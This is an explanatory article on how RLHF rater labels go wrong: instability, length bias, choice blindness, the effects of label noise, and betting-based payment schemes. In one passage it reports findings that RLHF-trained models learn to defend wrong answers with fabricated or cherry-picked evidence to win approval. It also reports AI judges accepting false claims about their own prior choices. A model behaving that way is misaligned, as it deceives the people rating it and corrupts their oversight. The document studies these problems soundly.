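# Eliciting considered preferences from human raters by having them bet on their choices

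## What a considered preference is and why raters may not report one

Developers of large language models rely on human judgments for much of a model's final training. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the chosen one. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people they pay to judge the answers are called raters, also called annotators or labellers.

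A rater's choice records what one person picked at one moment, often after a minute or two. The same person might pick differently after checking the facts and thinking it over. Economists see the same problem when shoppers face a new product or voters face an unfamiliar ballot. Some propose having people bet money on what others will answer, or on what they themselves will choose later, with stakes large enough to make finding out worth the effort. The main theoretical work, *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), proves results about bets on other people's answers and leaves testing to future work. It discusses products and committees, not raters of AI output, so applying its results to raters requires separate evidence.

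### From a comparison to a reward

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces collect more, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models to record how strongly the rater preferred an answer. But almost everyone reduces the rating to chosen and rejected before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF.

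From many such records the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, the reward r, for any answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the last stage, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference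 optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

The formula allows for inconsistency. If 27 raters in 100 pick B, the fitted reward gap between A and B is about 1, and the 27 choices are treated as noise. The basic version also assumes that all raters share one set of rewards. Liu and colleagues describe variants that multiply the gap by a reliability number for each rater, so that an unreliable rater's choices are modelled as closer to random. These variants model carelessness reasonably well, but they poorly model raters who are all wrong in the same direction.

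### One label, several causes

Suppose a user asks whether pasta needs more or less cooking time at 3,000 metres than at sea level. Answer A is four confident paragraphs that recommend taking the pasta out early because water boils sooner at that height, with further advice on salting the water and on the sauce. Answer B is two sentences explaining that water boils at roughly 90°C at that height, so the pasta cooks more slowly and needs a few extra minutes. A rater picks A, although B is right.

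The rater may have noticed the error in answer A and chosen it anyway, because she wants its advice about sauce and thinks the error won't matter, since any cook tastes the pasta before draining it. That choice reflects her values, even if it sounds odd. She may mistakenly believe water that boils sooner also cooks food sooner. She may know better but have skimmed the answers and picked A because it was longer. Or she may have had no idea which was better and clicked the left-hand box. The developer records the same preference in every case, and the reward model shifts slightly towards long, confident, wrong answers.

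Even experts tend to favor longer answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to compare legal work that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and picked the higher-quality version 67% of the time. The team then regenerated the weaker versions to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the altered pairs. About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because careful legal work covers more edge cases and so tends to be longer. The experiment left open whether the lawyers valued thoroughness or used length as a shortcut for judging quality.

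Training can make the rater's job even harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. It also cites a finding that models trained this way learn to defend wrong answers by fabricating or cherry-picking evidence more convincingly, which raises human approval while correctness barely changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models favour vague and jargon-filled answers more than people do. No payment to raters would fix this, because the problem arises after they have finished.

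Watching how raters read can distinguish some of the causes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow raters through pairs of answers, and suggests treating abnormally fast reading as a sign of a poor label and repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence. That would help identify the skimmer and perhaps the guesser, but it would not distinguish the sauce-lover from the rater with the wrong physics, since both may read every word at a normal pace.

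### What more labels can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them. Suppose raters give numerical scores, and write each score as the value the rater would find on full evaluation plus an error. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the average of n scores has error variance σ²/n. A hundred raters cut the typical error to a tenth. But if any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance becomes

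σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and no number of raters brings it below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.2, a hundred raters do slightly worse than five independent ones. An error that everyone shares in full, such as a common lean of two points towards long answers, does not shrink at all.

A majority vote can become less accurate as more people vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority of three, five or seven answers raised the miss rate further. This happens because, if each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below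 one half. In the milder conditions of the same experiment, where individuals were right more often than not, the majority was more accurate than the individual.

If 60% of raters in the pasta example pick A because they hold the mistaken theory of boiling, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is wrong 71% of the time. A reward model fitted to the separate labels learns a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. Ten thousand more labels would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

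Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a better statistical model could recover what raters really want from their choices alone. Models of noisy choice miss the systematic ways people depart from their own interests, and a list of known biases may leave out important ones. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that a person is choosing against everything she wants, because that hypothesis can fit her behaviour equally well. Separating errors from values requires other information, such as a second look, a prediction or a known fact.

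### Considered preferences and mistakes

A considered preference is what a person would prefer after learning what is relevant to the choice and thinking it through. A person makes a mistake when her choice differs from her considered preference. The sauce-lover made no mistake. The rater with the wrong physics made one if the right physics would have moved her to B, and the skimmer made one if reading properly would have changed her choice. A guesser who happens to pick what she would have chosen on reflection also made no mistake, though her label deserves little trust.

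Economists often model only the learning. Camara and colleagues use the term "informed preferences" for the preferences people would have if they had processed all the information available to them. In their model, each person has a value for an option but does not know it at first. She can discover it through full evaluation, which takes effort and which they call a "revealing signal". Her reporting error is the value she reports minus the value she would discover this way. Someone who tries a product for a week before naming a price has come close to full evaluation.

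The model rests on the assumption that there is already a value to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. Lambert adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how one frames the choice. If so, the same person might reflect carefully twice and reach different preferences. How much this matters depends on the question. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert compares choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with answering who is president of the United States. The president's name is a matter of record, but a considered preference between the poems is only as stable as the reader's tendency to settle on one of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers do settle.

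One practical stand-in is to ask the same person again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate a rater's stable reading of an item from the item's difficulty, the rater's general habits and momentary lapses. In one analysis, they count a label as an error if, two months later, the rater rejects both the label and her own written explanation for it. This method needs no outside judge, but it would miss the pasta rater, because she will probably still believe then that water which boils sooner cooks sooner.

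### How a payment can reward honesty

Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible when answering truthfully is in the person's interest. The standard example is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM. A person states what an item is worth to her, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if her stated value is at least as high. Suppose a month's use of a chatbot is worth $6 to her. If she states $8 and the price is $7, she pays $7 for something worth $6. If she states $4 and the price is $5, she misses a $1 gain. Stating $6 avoids both outcomes, and she gains nothing by misstating her value because it doesn't affect the price she pays.

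BDM gives her a reason to report honestly what she thinks now. It may give her very little reason to find out more, and if learning what the chatbot is good for takes a day, she will sensibly report a guess. Bets are meant to supply the missing reason, and they work through a proper scoring rule: a payment for forecasts under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay. The quadratic score is a common one. A rater reports a probability q that something will happen. Let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. She earns

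S = 1 − (x − q)²

Suppose she really believes the probability is p. Then her expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report q appears only in the last term, which increases her expected penalty unless q = p. The choice of rule matters because some plausible alternatives reward misreporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between x and q, a rater who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

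The middle term, p(1 − p), shrinks as she becomes surer, so she can also expect to earn more by learning. At $10 a point, a rater stuck at 50% expects $7.50. If some study would move her to a justified 90% or 10%, she can expect $9.10, so the study is worth $1.60 to her, and larger stakes raise that figure in proportion. Small errors in reporting cost her little. If she reports 80% when she believes 70%, her expected payment falls by ten cents. This assumes that she cares about expected money and can follow the rule.

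The schemes differ in the outcome they check a forecast against. In a bet on other raters' answers, the pasta rater might predict what share of her colleagues will pick A. The bet does not reward agreement, since she can choose B herself and still forecast that 60% will choose A. Ideally, she studies the question to predict better and learns what she herself thinks along the way, but she may study her colleagues' misconceptions instead. In a bet on her own later choice, she predicts which answer she will pick after, say, an hour with a cookery reference. Her pay then depends on her own reflection, but she also controls the outcome, so she can win by repeating her first choice whatever she has learned.

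### What a rater's judgment is for

Whether a label is wrong also depends on why the developer asked for it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) sets out three accounts of why developers ask for labels, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A mistake is any answer the designers would overrule, whatever the rater's own considered preference. If the designers want correct cooking times, the rater who loves the sauce is wrong. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work under this account. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with 75% as a soft threshold.

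Raters may instead supply evidence of something the designers do not already know. If that is a fact, a rater is mistaken when her answer doesn't match it, even if she is sincere. If it is what a community thinks, she errs by misjudging the community or, if she is one member of a representative sample, by misreporting her own view. Coyne reads Anthropic's early RLHF work, which let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, as fitting this account.

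On the authority account, raters get a say because they are a random or representative group with some standing to decide. He compares them to a "mini-legislature". Such a body has no outside standard to meet, so the sauce-lover's vote counts, and about the only mistake a rater can make is to choose something they would reject on reflection.

The idea of a considered preference is therefore most useful under authority, and under evidence when the target is what a population wants. When the target is a fact, the idea is useful only to the extent that reflection leads people to the truth. Coyne also notes that instructions seldom specify which job raters are doing. Asked to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater may apply company policy and another her own conscience, which he thinks may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He proposes collecting separate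 judgments for separate qualities, using evidence for factual accuracy, extension for tone, and authority for some political controversies. For the pasta pair, that means asking about the cooking time and the sauce advice separately.

### Time and confidence

The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project includes several questions about rater error. On its *Cognitive Science* page, AISI assumes that a model's outputs have a quality one could know in principle, which is close to Coyne's evidence about facts, and treats designing the rating process as a mechanism design problem. It asks whether pooling raters' answers, or letting raters discuss a case first, improves the result. It also asks whether surface features such as tone and crispness can help people judge an AI model in fields where they are not experts.

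Two of its questions bear on bets. One is whether developers should weight labels by the raters' stated confidence, either by discounting particular choices or by discounting raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This would reduce the weight of the guesser's labels but not those of the rater with the wrong physics, because she is sure. It also gives raters who want their choices to count a reason to overstate their confidence, unless something like the quadratic score penalizes overstatement.

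The other question is whether more time to reflect helps enough to make up for the labels lost, and whether people can learn how long a choice deserves. AISI notes that the best policy is to be quick on both very easy and very hard choices. Whether extra time helps overall depends on the kind of error. If raters take twice as long, a fixed budget of hours yields half as many labels, so when errors are independent, the extra time is worthwhile only if it at least halves the error variance of each label. When raters share an error, such as favouring the longer answer when they skim, collecting more labels does little to reduce it, so even a modest gain from slower reading can justify having fewer labels.

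## What rating data show about the stability of raters' choices

The simplest check on a label is to show the same rater the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which paid raters compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with notes about the rater and one without. Three days later, ten of the raters judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few raters, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

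Agreement of 68% could arise in more than one way. Suppose a rater picks her preferred answer in each pair with probability p each time she is asked. She makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80%. That is a fairly strong preference, equivalent to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. But she would also agree with herself 68% of the time if she had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. (Both calculations ignore ties.) A developer could train on the first kind of data as it stands, but would want to discard most of the second kind.

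### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data contain many of them.

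They place ratings on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about the rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing. The rater puts together a constructed preference on the spot from whatever catches her attention, so it reveals something, but different wording might have produced a different answer. A genuine preference holds up over time and across wordings, though it may still be forming. Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for measurement artifacts, which come from a confusing task or a lapse in reading. "Genuine" here means roughly "stable", which is weaker than "considered", so the pasta rater with the wrong physics still has a genuine preference.

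Two public datasets were examined for instability in raters' choices. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies in conversation. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people recruited online to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They picked mostly borderline prompts, so one would expect more wavering than in ordinary rating work.

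Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms includes planned retests, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and rises to 55% in a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs.

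In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
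| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The table includes only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also relied on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which is largely why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The PRISM raters were also scoring replies within whole conversations. One of them gave the same "You're welcome" message 100 on one occasion and 50 on another, which looks less odd if the advice before it was good the first time and poor the second.

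PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so for this dataset Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

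On average, raters scored the second reactor prompt 15 points lower. If the two prompts are equivalent, the wording shifts scores in a common direction, and adding more raters would not remove the effect. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone might reasonably read the second as closer to a question about running the plant.

In each of the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, but 8% of responses rated the other prompt more harmful by more than 15 points. One pair asked which household items people use to injure themselves, with and without a stated wish to avoid the risks. The researchers expected raters to find the version with the stated wish less harmful. A rater who thinks such assurances are a cover story would deliberately rate that version more harmful, and the researchers concede that some reversed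 ratings may reflect unusual values.

### Whether filtering removes mistakes or unusual values

If unstable ratings are noise, discarding the least stable raters should help. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms using a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They then divided that by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything she had rated. The ratio is near 0 if a rater scores prompts on the same theme alike, and near 1 if her scores vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts she rated.

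Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. The correlation between a rater's ratio and her average score was −0.65, so the "inconsistent" raters also tended to be more lenient. Dropping the more inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or between 6 and 7 points. Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves.

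Filtering raters by consistency may also change fewer majority verdicts than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five raters and classified each prompt by majority, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% is very close to 28 out of 150, so it may add the two comparisons together. Even at 11.3%, about one verdict in nine would depend on which raters the developer keeps.

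It is much harder to tell whether those flips correct mistakes. Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe requests. One rater might score five privacy prompts 5, 30, 50, 70 and 95 because they range from innocent to dangerous. If she judges every theme that way, her ratio will be close to 1. Another rater might give every privacy prompt about 60 and every child safety prompt about 95, which would put his ratio close to 0. The filter would remove her and keep him, even though she may well have read more carefully.

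Leniency also partly reflects who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, most of which comes from differences between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio, so the filter does not single out an obvious group. But the filter does remove lenient people, and if they would still be lenient after reflection, a reward model trained on the remaining ratings will be stricter than the raters as a whole would want.

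Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, had better data for this question, because other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one dataset, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot exchanges, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 40 of 207 crowdworkers spammed a survey about their work. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common methods for spotting bad raters, which mostly look for people whose answers don't fit with everyone else's. On the safety data, two of the methods classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and on the survey data none of the methods did at any removal rate. Once removals passed about 5%, the average answers moved away from those of the honest raters, because the methods were often discarding people who disagreed with the others but weren't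 spammers.

Most spammers looked statistically like honest raters. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, and someone who does that would pass a repeat test perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter compares each rater with herself, so these results don't apply to it directly, but discarding half the raters is far more than 5%.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. For routine work, they suggest a lighter check: repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 job. They also suggest an "unsure" option and pay that does not penalise slow reading.

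### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People missed most of the swaps and confidently explained choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether it happens when people rate AI answers.

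Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset and explained half of their choices in writing. On four of each rater's ten explanation pages, the software showed only the answer the rater had rejected, under a heading that said it was the one selected. Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. For example, when asked to compare answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one rater chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The rater then praised the substitute, which describes Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

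In the other 91% of cases, raters may still have preferred one answer to the other. Of the 200 explanations, 69 gave reasons that matched the rater's original choice, 71 were too vague to match either answer, and only 42 clearly defended the substitute. Nine raters who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so they had apparently noticed it and chosen not to mention it. The experiment suggests that many raters are not firmly committed to a choice moments after making it, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong or whether choosing an answer makes people like it more. Laboratory experiments have tested the latter separately.

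Wu then tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on about 160,000 pairs after reversing a random share of the labels. For a small model, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. For a larger model, it took about 33%. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is the share of test pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

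The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy is so insensitive. Suppose the true reward gap is 1, so that raters pick the better answer with probability p = 73%. Reversing a share s of the labels changes that probability to

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

When 10% of the labels are reversed, the better answer wins 68% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.78. At 30%, those figures fall to 59% and 0.37. An ideally fitted model still ranks the pair correctly in both cases, and continues to until half the labels are reversed, when the gap falls to zero.

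The shrinking gap matters when a developer uses the rewards to choose among answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model select the best, and judged the selections with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The model trained with half the labels reversed selected answers no better than random ones. Yet that model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the selections were improving.

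Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, it nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If raters waver most on close pairs, as one would expect, tests with random errors understate the harm from wavering. But Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas wavering raters would get perhaps half of them wrong.

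Wu also ran a version with fifteen AI models as judges, all older than today's leading models. When Wu told the models they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, nine almost always corrected the error as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Some did much worse when their earlier reply contained only the choice, and one model went from accepting the false claim 1.5% of the time to accepting it 52% of the time. In another condition, Wu stated the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, and the median model switched 91% of the time.

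### Shifts in a rater's state

Some of the variation between sessions may be systematic. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress, such as long exposure to distressing material, could change what raters reward. They call this change a rater state shift, and a rater state confound when it affects the recorded label. They predict that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. This is only a hypothesis, since the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and they cite no direct evidence that strain has altered preference labels.

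Their calculation shows why a modest shift could matter. If a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing the reassuring answer by δ, the overall probability moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. In the last stage of training, the ideal effect on the odds of producing the reassuring answer is a factor of

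e^(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These are illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured f or δ for real raters.

Measuring them would require records that datasets usually lack. Researchers typically get the prompt, the two answers, the label and often a timestamp. They may not get reliable rater identifiers, which they need to follow one person through a session. They usually can't see what a rater had read earlier, how long she had been working, when she took breaks, how heavy her workload was or what support she had. Logs of who received which tasks are often missing too, so it is hard to tell whether someone ranking chatbot answers had spent the previous week labelling violent content.

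Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose rough substitutes, including the recent share of prompts on sensitive topics and session lengths inferred from timestamps. Their hypothesis would gain support if preferences changed with these measures after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and lose support if preferences stayed the same. They also plan a pilot study to check the output of three versions of one model for unusual reassurance, but this could have many causes besides the raters.

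Even if a rater's choices clearly drifted over time, we still wouldn't know whether to trust the earlier or later labels. The rater might have grown tired and started to overlook errors in soothing answers, or might have learned something about what helps people in distress after reading their messages for a week.

### When principles conflict

Raters' labels can also be compared with a list of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, using two public safety datasets and 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each principle. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. The rater then has to decide which principle matters more, and neither choice is a mistake under the principles. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude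 discretion, by analogy with judges.

They estimated the raters' priorities from these conflicts with a formula like Bradley-Terry's, in which principles compete instead of answers. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the principles against conspiracy theories, against racism and sexism, and against cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. But the analysis treats all of a dataset's raters as a single annotator, so it can't distinguish one person whose priorities keep changing from two people whose priorities are stable but different.

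Raters' choices are more troubling when at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other. Raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in the second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Many are probably mistakes, but some raters may have followed a principle that wasn't on the list, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some that were. The rate also varied with the judge. On Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 rejected the answer the principles favoured 15.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3%, and fatigue presumably doesn't explain those rejections. Reward models trained on the human labels rejected it about 22% of the time, so they had learned much of the raters' disagreement with the principles, whatever its cause.

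### Which of two answers is the considered one

The rater who scored the same reply about Kanye West 87 on one occasion and 54 on another may have skimmed it the first time and later noticed that it dodged the question. She may instead have read it carefully the first time and been bored the second. Or she may find both views of the reply reasonable and have no settled opinion. The dataset would contain the same two scores in all three cases, and she might never endorse their average, 70.5.

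Choosing the more stable raters doesn't solve this, because the pasta rater would pass any consistency test. A colleague who shared her mistake but looked up the physics between sessions would fail for switching to the right answer.

The same difficulty affects bets on a rater's own later choice. If she will repeat her choice with probability 68%, the quadratic score gives her an expected 0.78 points for reporting 68% and 0.68 points for claiming to be certain. The bet rewards her for knowing how changeable she is. It rewards her for predicting her considered preference only if something between the two choices, such as new evidence or time to think, makes the second choice better than the first. Researchers have to control what people learn before they choose again to find out whether it does.

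## Theory: paying raters to predict each other's valuations

A rater who bets on what other people will say can't win just by repeating her own view, and she may have to learn something to do well. Camara and colleagues show that these bets can reveal the average value people would place on an option if they were informed, provided raters expect each other to do the work of becoming informed, but not how many people hold each view.

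### Values, costs and benchmarks

In the theory's running example, OpenAI wants to know before launch what people would pay to upgrade from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The upgrade is worth v to a given person. She does not know v at first, and it can be negative because she might prefer GPT-4.

Part of her value is personal, and part depends on something everyone shares, such as whether the new model is any good at common tasks. Camara and colleagues represent the shared part as a hidden state that determines how values are spread across the population, from which the researcher recruits people at random. Someone who knew the state could learn nothing more about one person's value from another's. But nobody observes it at the start, so a person who finds the upgrade useful has some reason to think others will too, and the bets rely on that link.

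She can learn more at a cost. She might read a review, try one task or ask a friend, and from each inquiry she may learn about herself, the state or both. Anything she already knows counts as a costless inquiry. The theory assumes that full evaluation is possible at some finite cost, however large, and that one inquiry does not preclude another.

Her payoff is

v·x + t − c

where x is 1 if she gets the upgrade and 0 if she does not, t is the money she receives (negative if she pays), and c is the cost of whatever she chose to find out. She cares only about the expected total, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth exactly $50 to her.

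The participants know the probability of each state, how values depend on the state, and what each inquiry costs. The researcher knows none of this and needs a payment scheme that works regardless, but the theory assumes he can recruit as many people and spend as much money as he likes.

Camara and colleagues compare his estimate with two benchmarks. The ex ante benchmark is the accuracy of the best guess someone could make without a survey, knowing the odds as well as the participants do. A survey that falls short of this benchmark is worse than no survey. The ex post benchmark is the accuracy of someone who has learned the state.

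### How plain BDM can do worse than guessing

*Explaining the BDM* recommends presenting BDM to participants as a list of simple choices, one for each possible price. If a participant has not looked into the item, her honest answers are guesses.

Guesses can mislead even when everyone makes them sensibly. Camara and colleagues give an example where the average report is 2/3 or 1/3 although the true average is always 1/2. The same numbers can arise with raters if a long written answer is worth $1 to half of them and nothing to the other half, and is equally likely to be polished or plain. Raters can skim the answer for free, but they can't tell style from substance by skimming. A polished answer seems useful to all of them, while a plain one seems useful only to those it would actually help.

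An answer is equally likely to be polished or plain and, independently, useful or useless to a given rater. A rater who skims it likes it unless it is both plain and useless. If she likes it, three equally likely cases remain, and the answer is useful to her in two of them. She therefore states a value of 67 cents, which is exactly right given what she knows. If the answer is polished, every rater who skims it states 67 cents, so the average is 67 cents. If it is plain, half of them state 67 cents and half state zero, so the average is 33 cents. The true average is 50 cents in both cases.

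Each rater has discounted her impression correctly, but their errors are correlated because the same polish affects every rater. Someone who knew the odds and guessed 50 cents would have been right every time, so plain BDM falls short of the ex ante benchmark.

Full evaluation would fix this, but BDM gives raters little reason to bother. Knowing her exact value helps a rater only if the price falls between that value and her guess. If prices are uniform over a range of width W that covers every possible value, full evaluation is worth

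Var(v) / 2W

to her, where Var(v) is the variance of her value given what she already knows. For the rater who liked the answer, the variance is 2/9, so with prices between $0 and $1 she gains 11 cents from evaluating. If reading the answer properly takes more than 11 cents' worth of her time, she will stick with her first impression.

The formula also shows that the choice of prices matters. If prices ran from $0 to $10 instead, evaluation would be worth about 1 cent, because most prices would be too high to make her hesitate. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (Mamadehussene and Sguera, 2023) uses a related argument to explain why people in BDM experiments state different values when the range of prices changes. It argues that people need effort to learn their own preferences, and that the prices change how much effort is worthwhile. People still report honestly what they have learned,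 so the changing values need not mean that the mechanism fails to be incentive compatible.

Choosing better prices gives the rater only a limited incentive to evaluate. Her decision is hardest at a price of 67 cents, and even if she knew she would face that price, evaluation would be worth only 22 cents to her. The answer is worth at most a dollar to her, which limits what she can lose by misjudging it. The researcher can't pay her for evaluating either, because he can't see whether she has done it.

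### Adding the bet

Camara and colleagues call their solution BDM-with-betting. Each person states her own value and forecasts the average value the others will state. The researcher runs BDM on the stated values and pays a bonus for accurate forecasts, using a proper scoring rule multiplied by λ, which sets the stakes. His estimate is the average of the stated values alone.

In the full version, people forecast a whole probability distribution. For the examples here, a single number is enough. A person starts with a fixed bonus and loses

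λ × (forecast − actual average)²

so her best forecast is the average she expects. Her expected loss is λ times the variance of the average, given what she knows. The average leaves out her own stated value, so she can't improve her bonus by misstating it.

For example, suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each person's value for the upgrade is the state plus or minus $1, decided by her own coin toss. In state 0, half the people value the upgrade at −$1 and half at $1. In state 1, half value it at $0 and half at $2, so the average value equals the state. Fully evaluating the upgrade costs $10. Prices are drawn uniformly between −$1 and $2, and a negative price means the researcher pays the person to take the upgrade.

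Before learning anything, she expects the upgrade to be worth 50 cents. Her value has a variance of 1.25 (0.25 from the state and 1 from the coin), and the price range is 3 wide. With BDM alone, evaluation is worth 1.25/6, or about 21 cents. Nobody will spend $10 on an evaluation worth 21 cents, so everyone states 50 cents and the researcher learns nothing.

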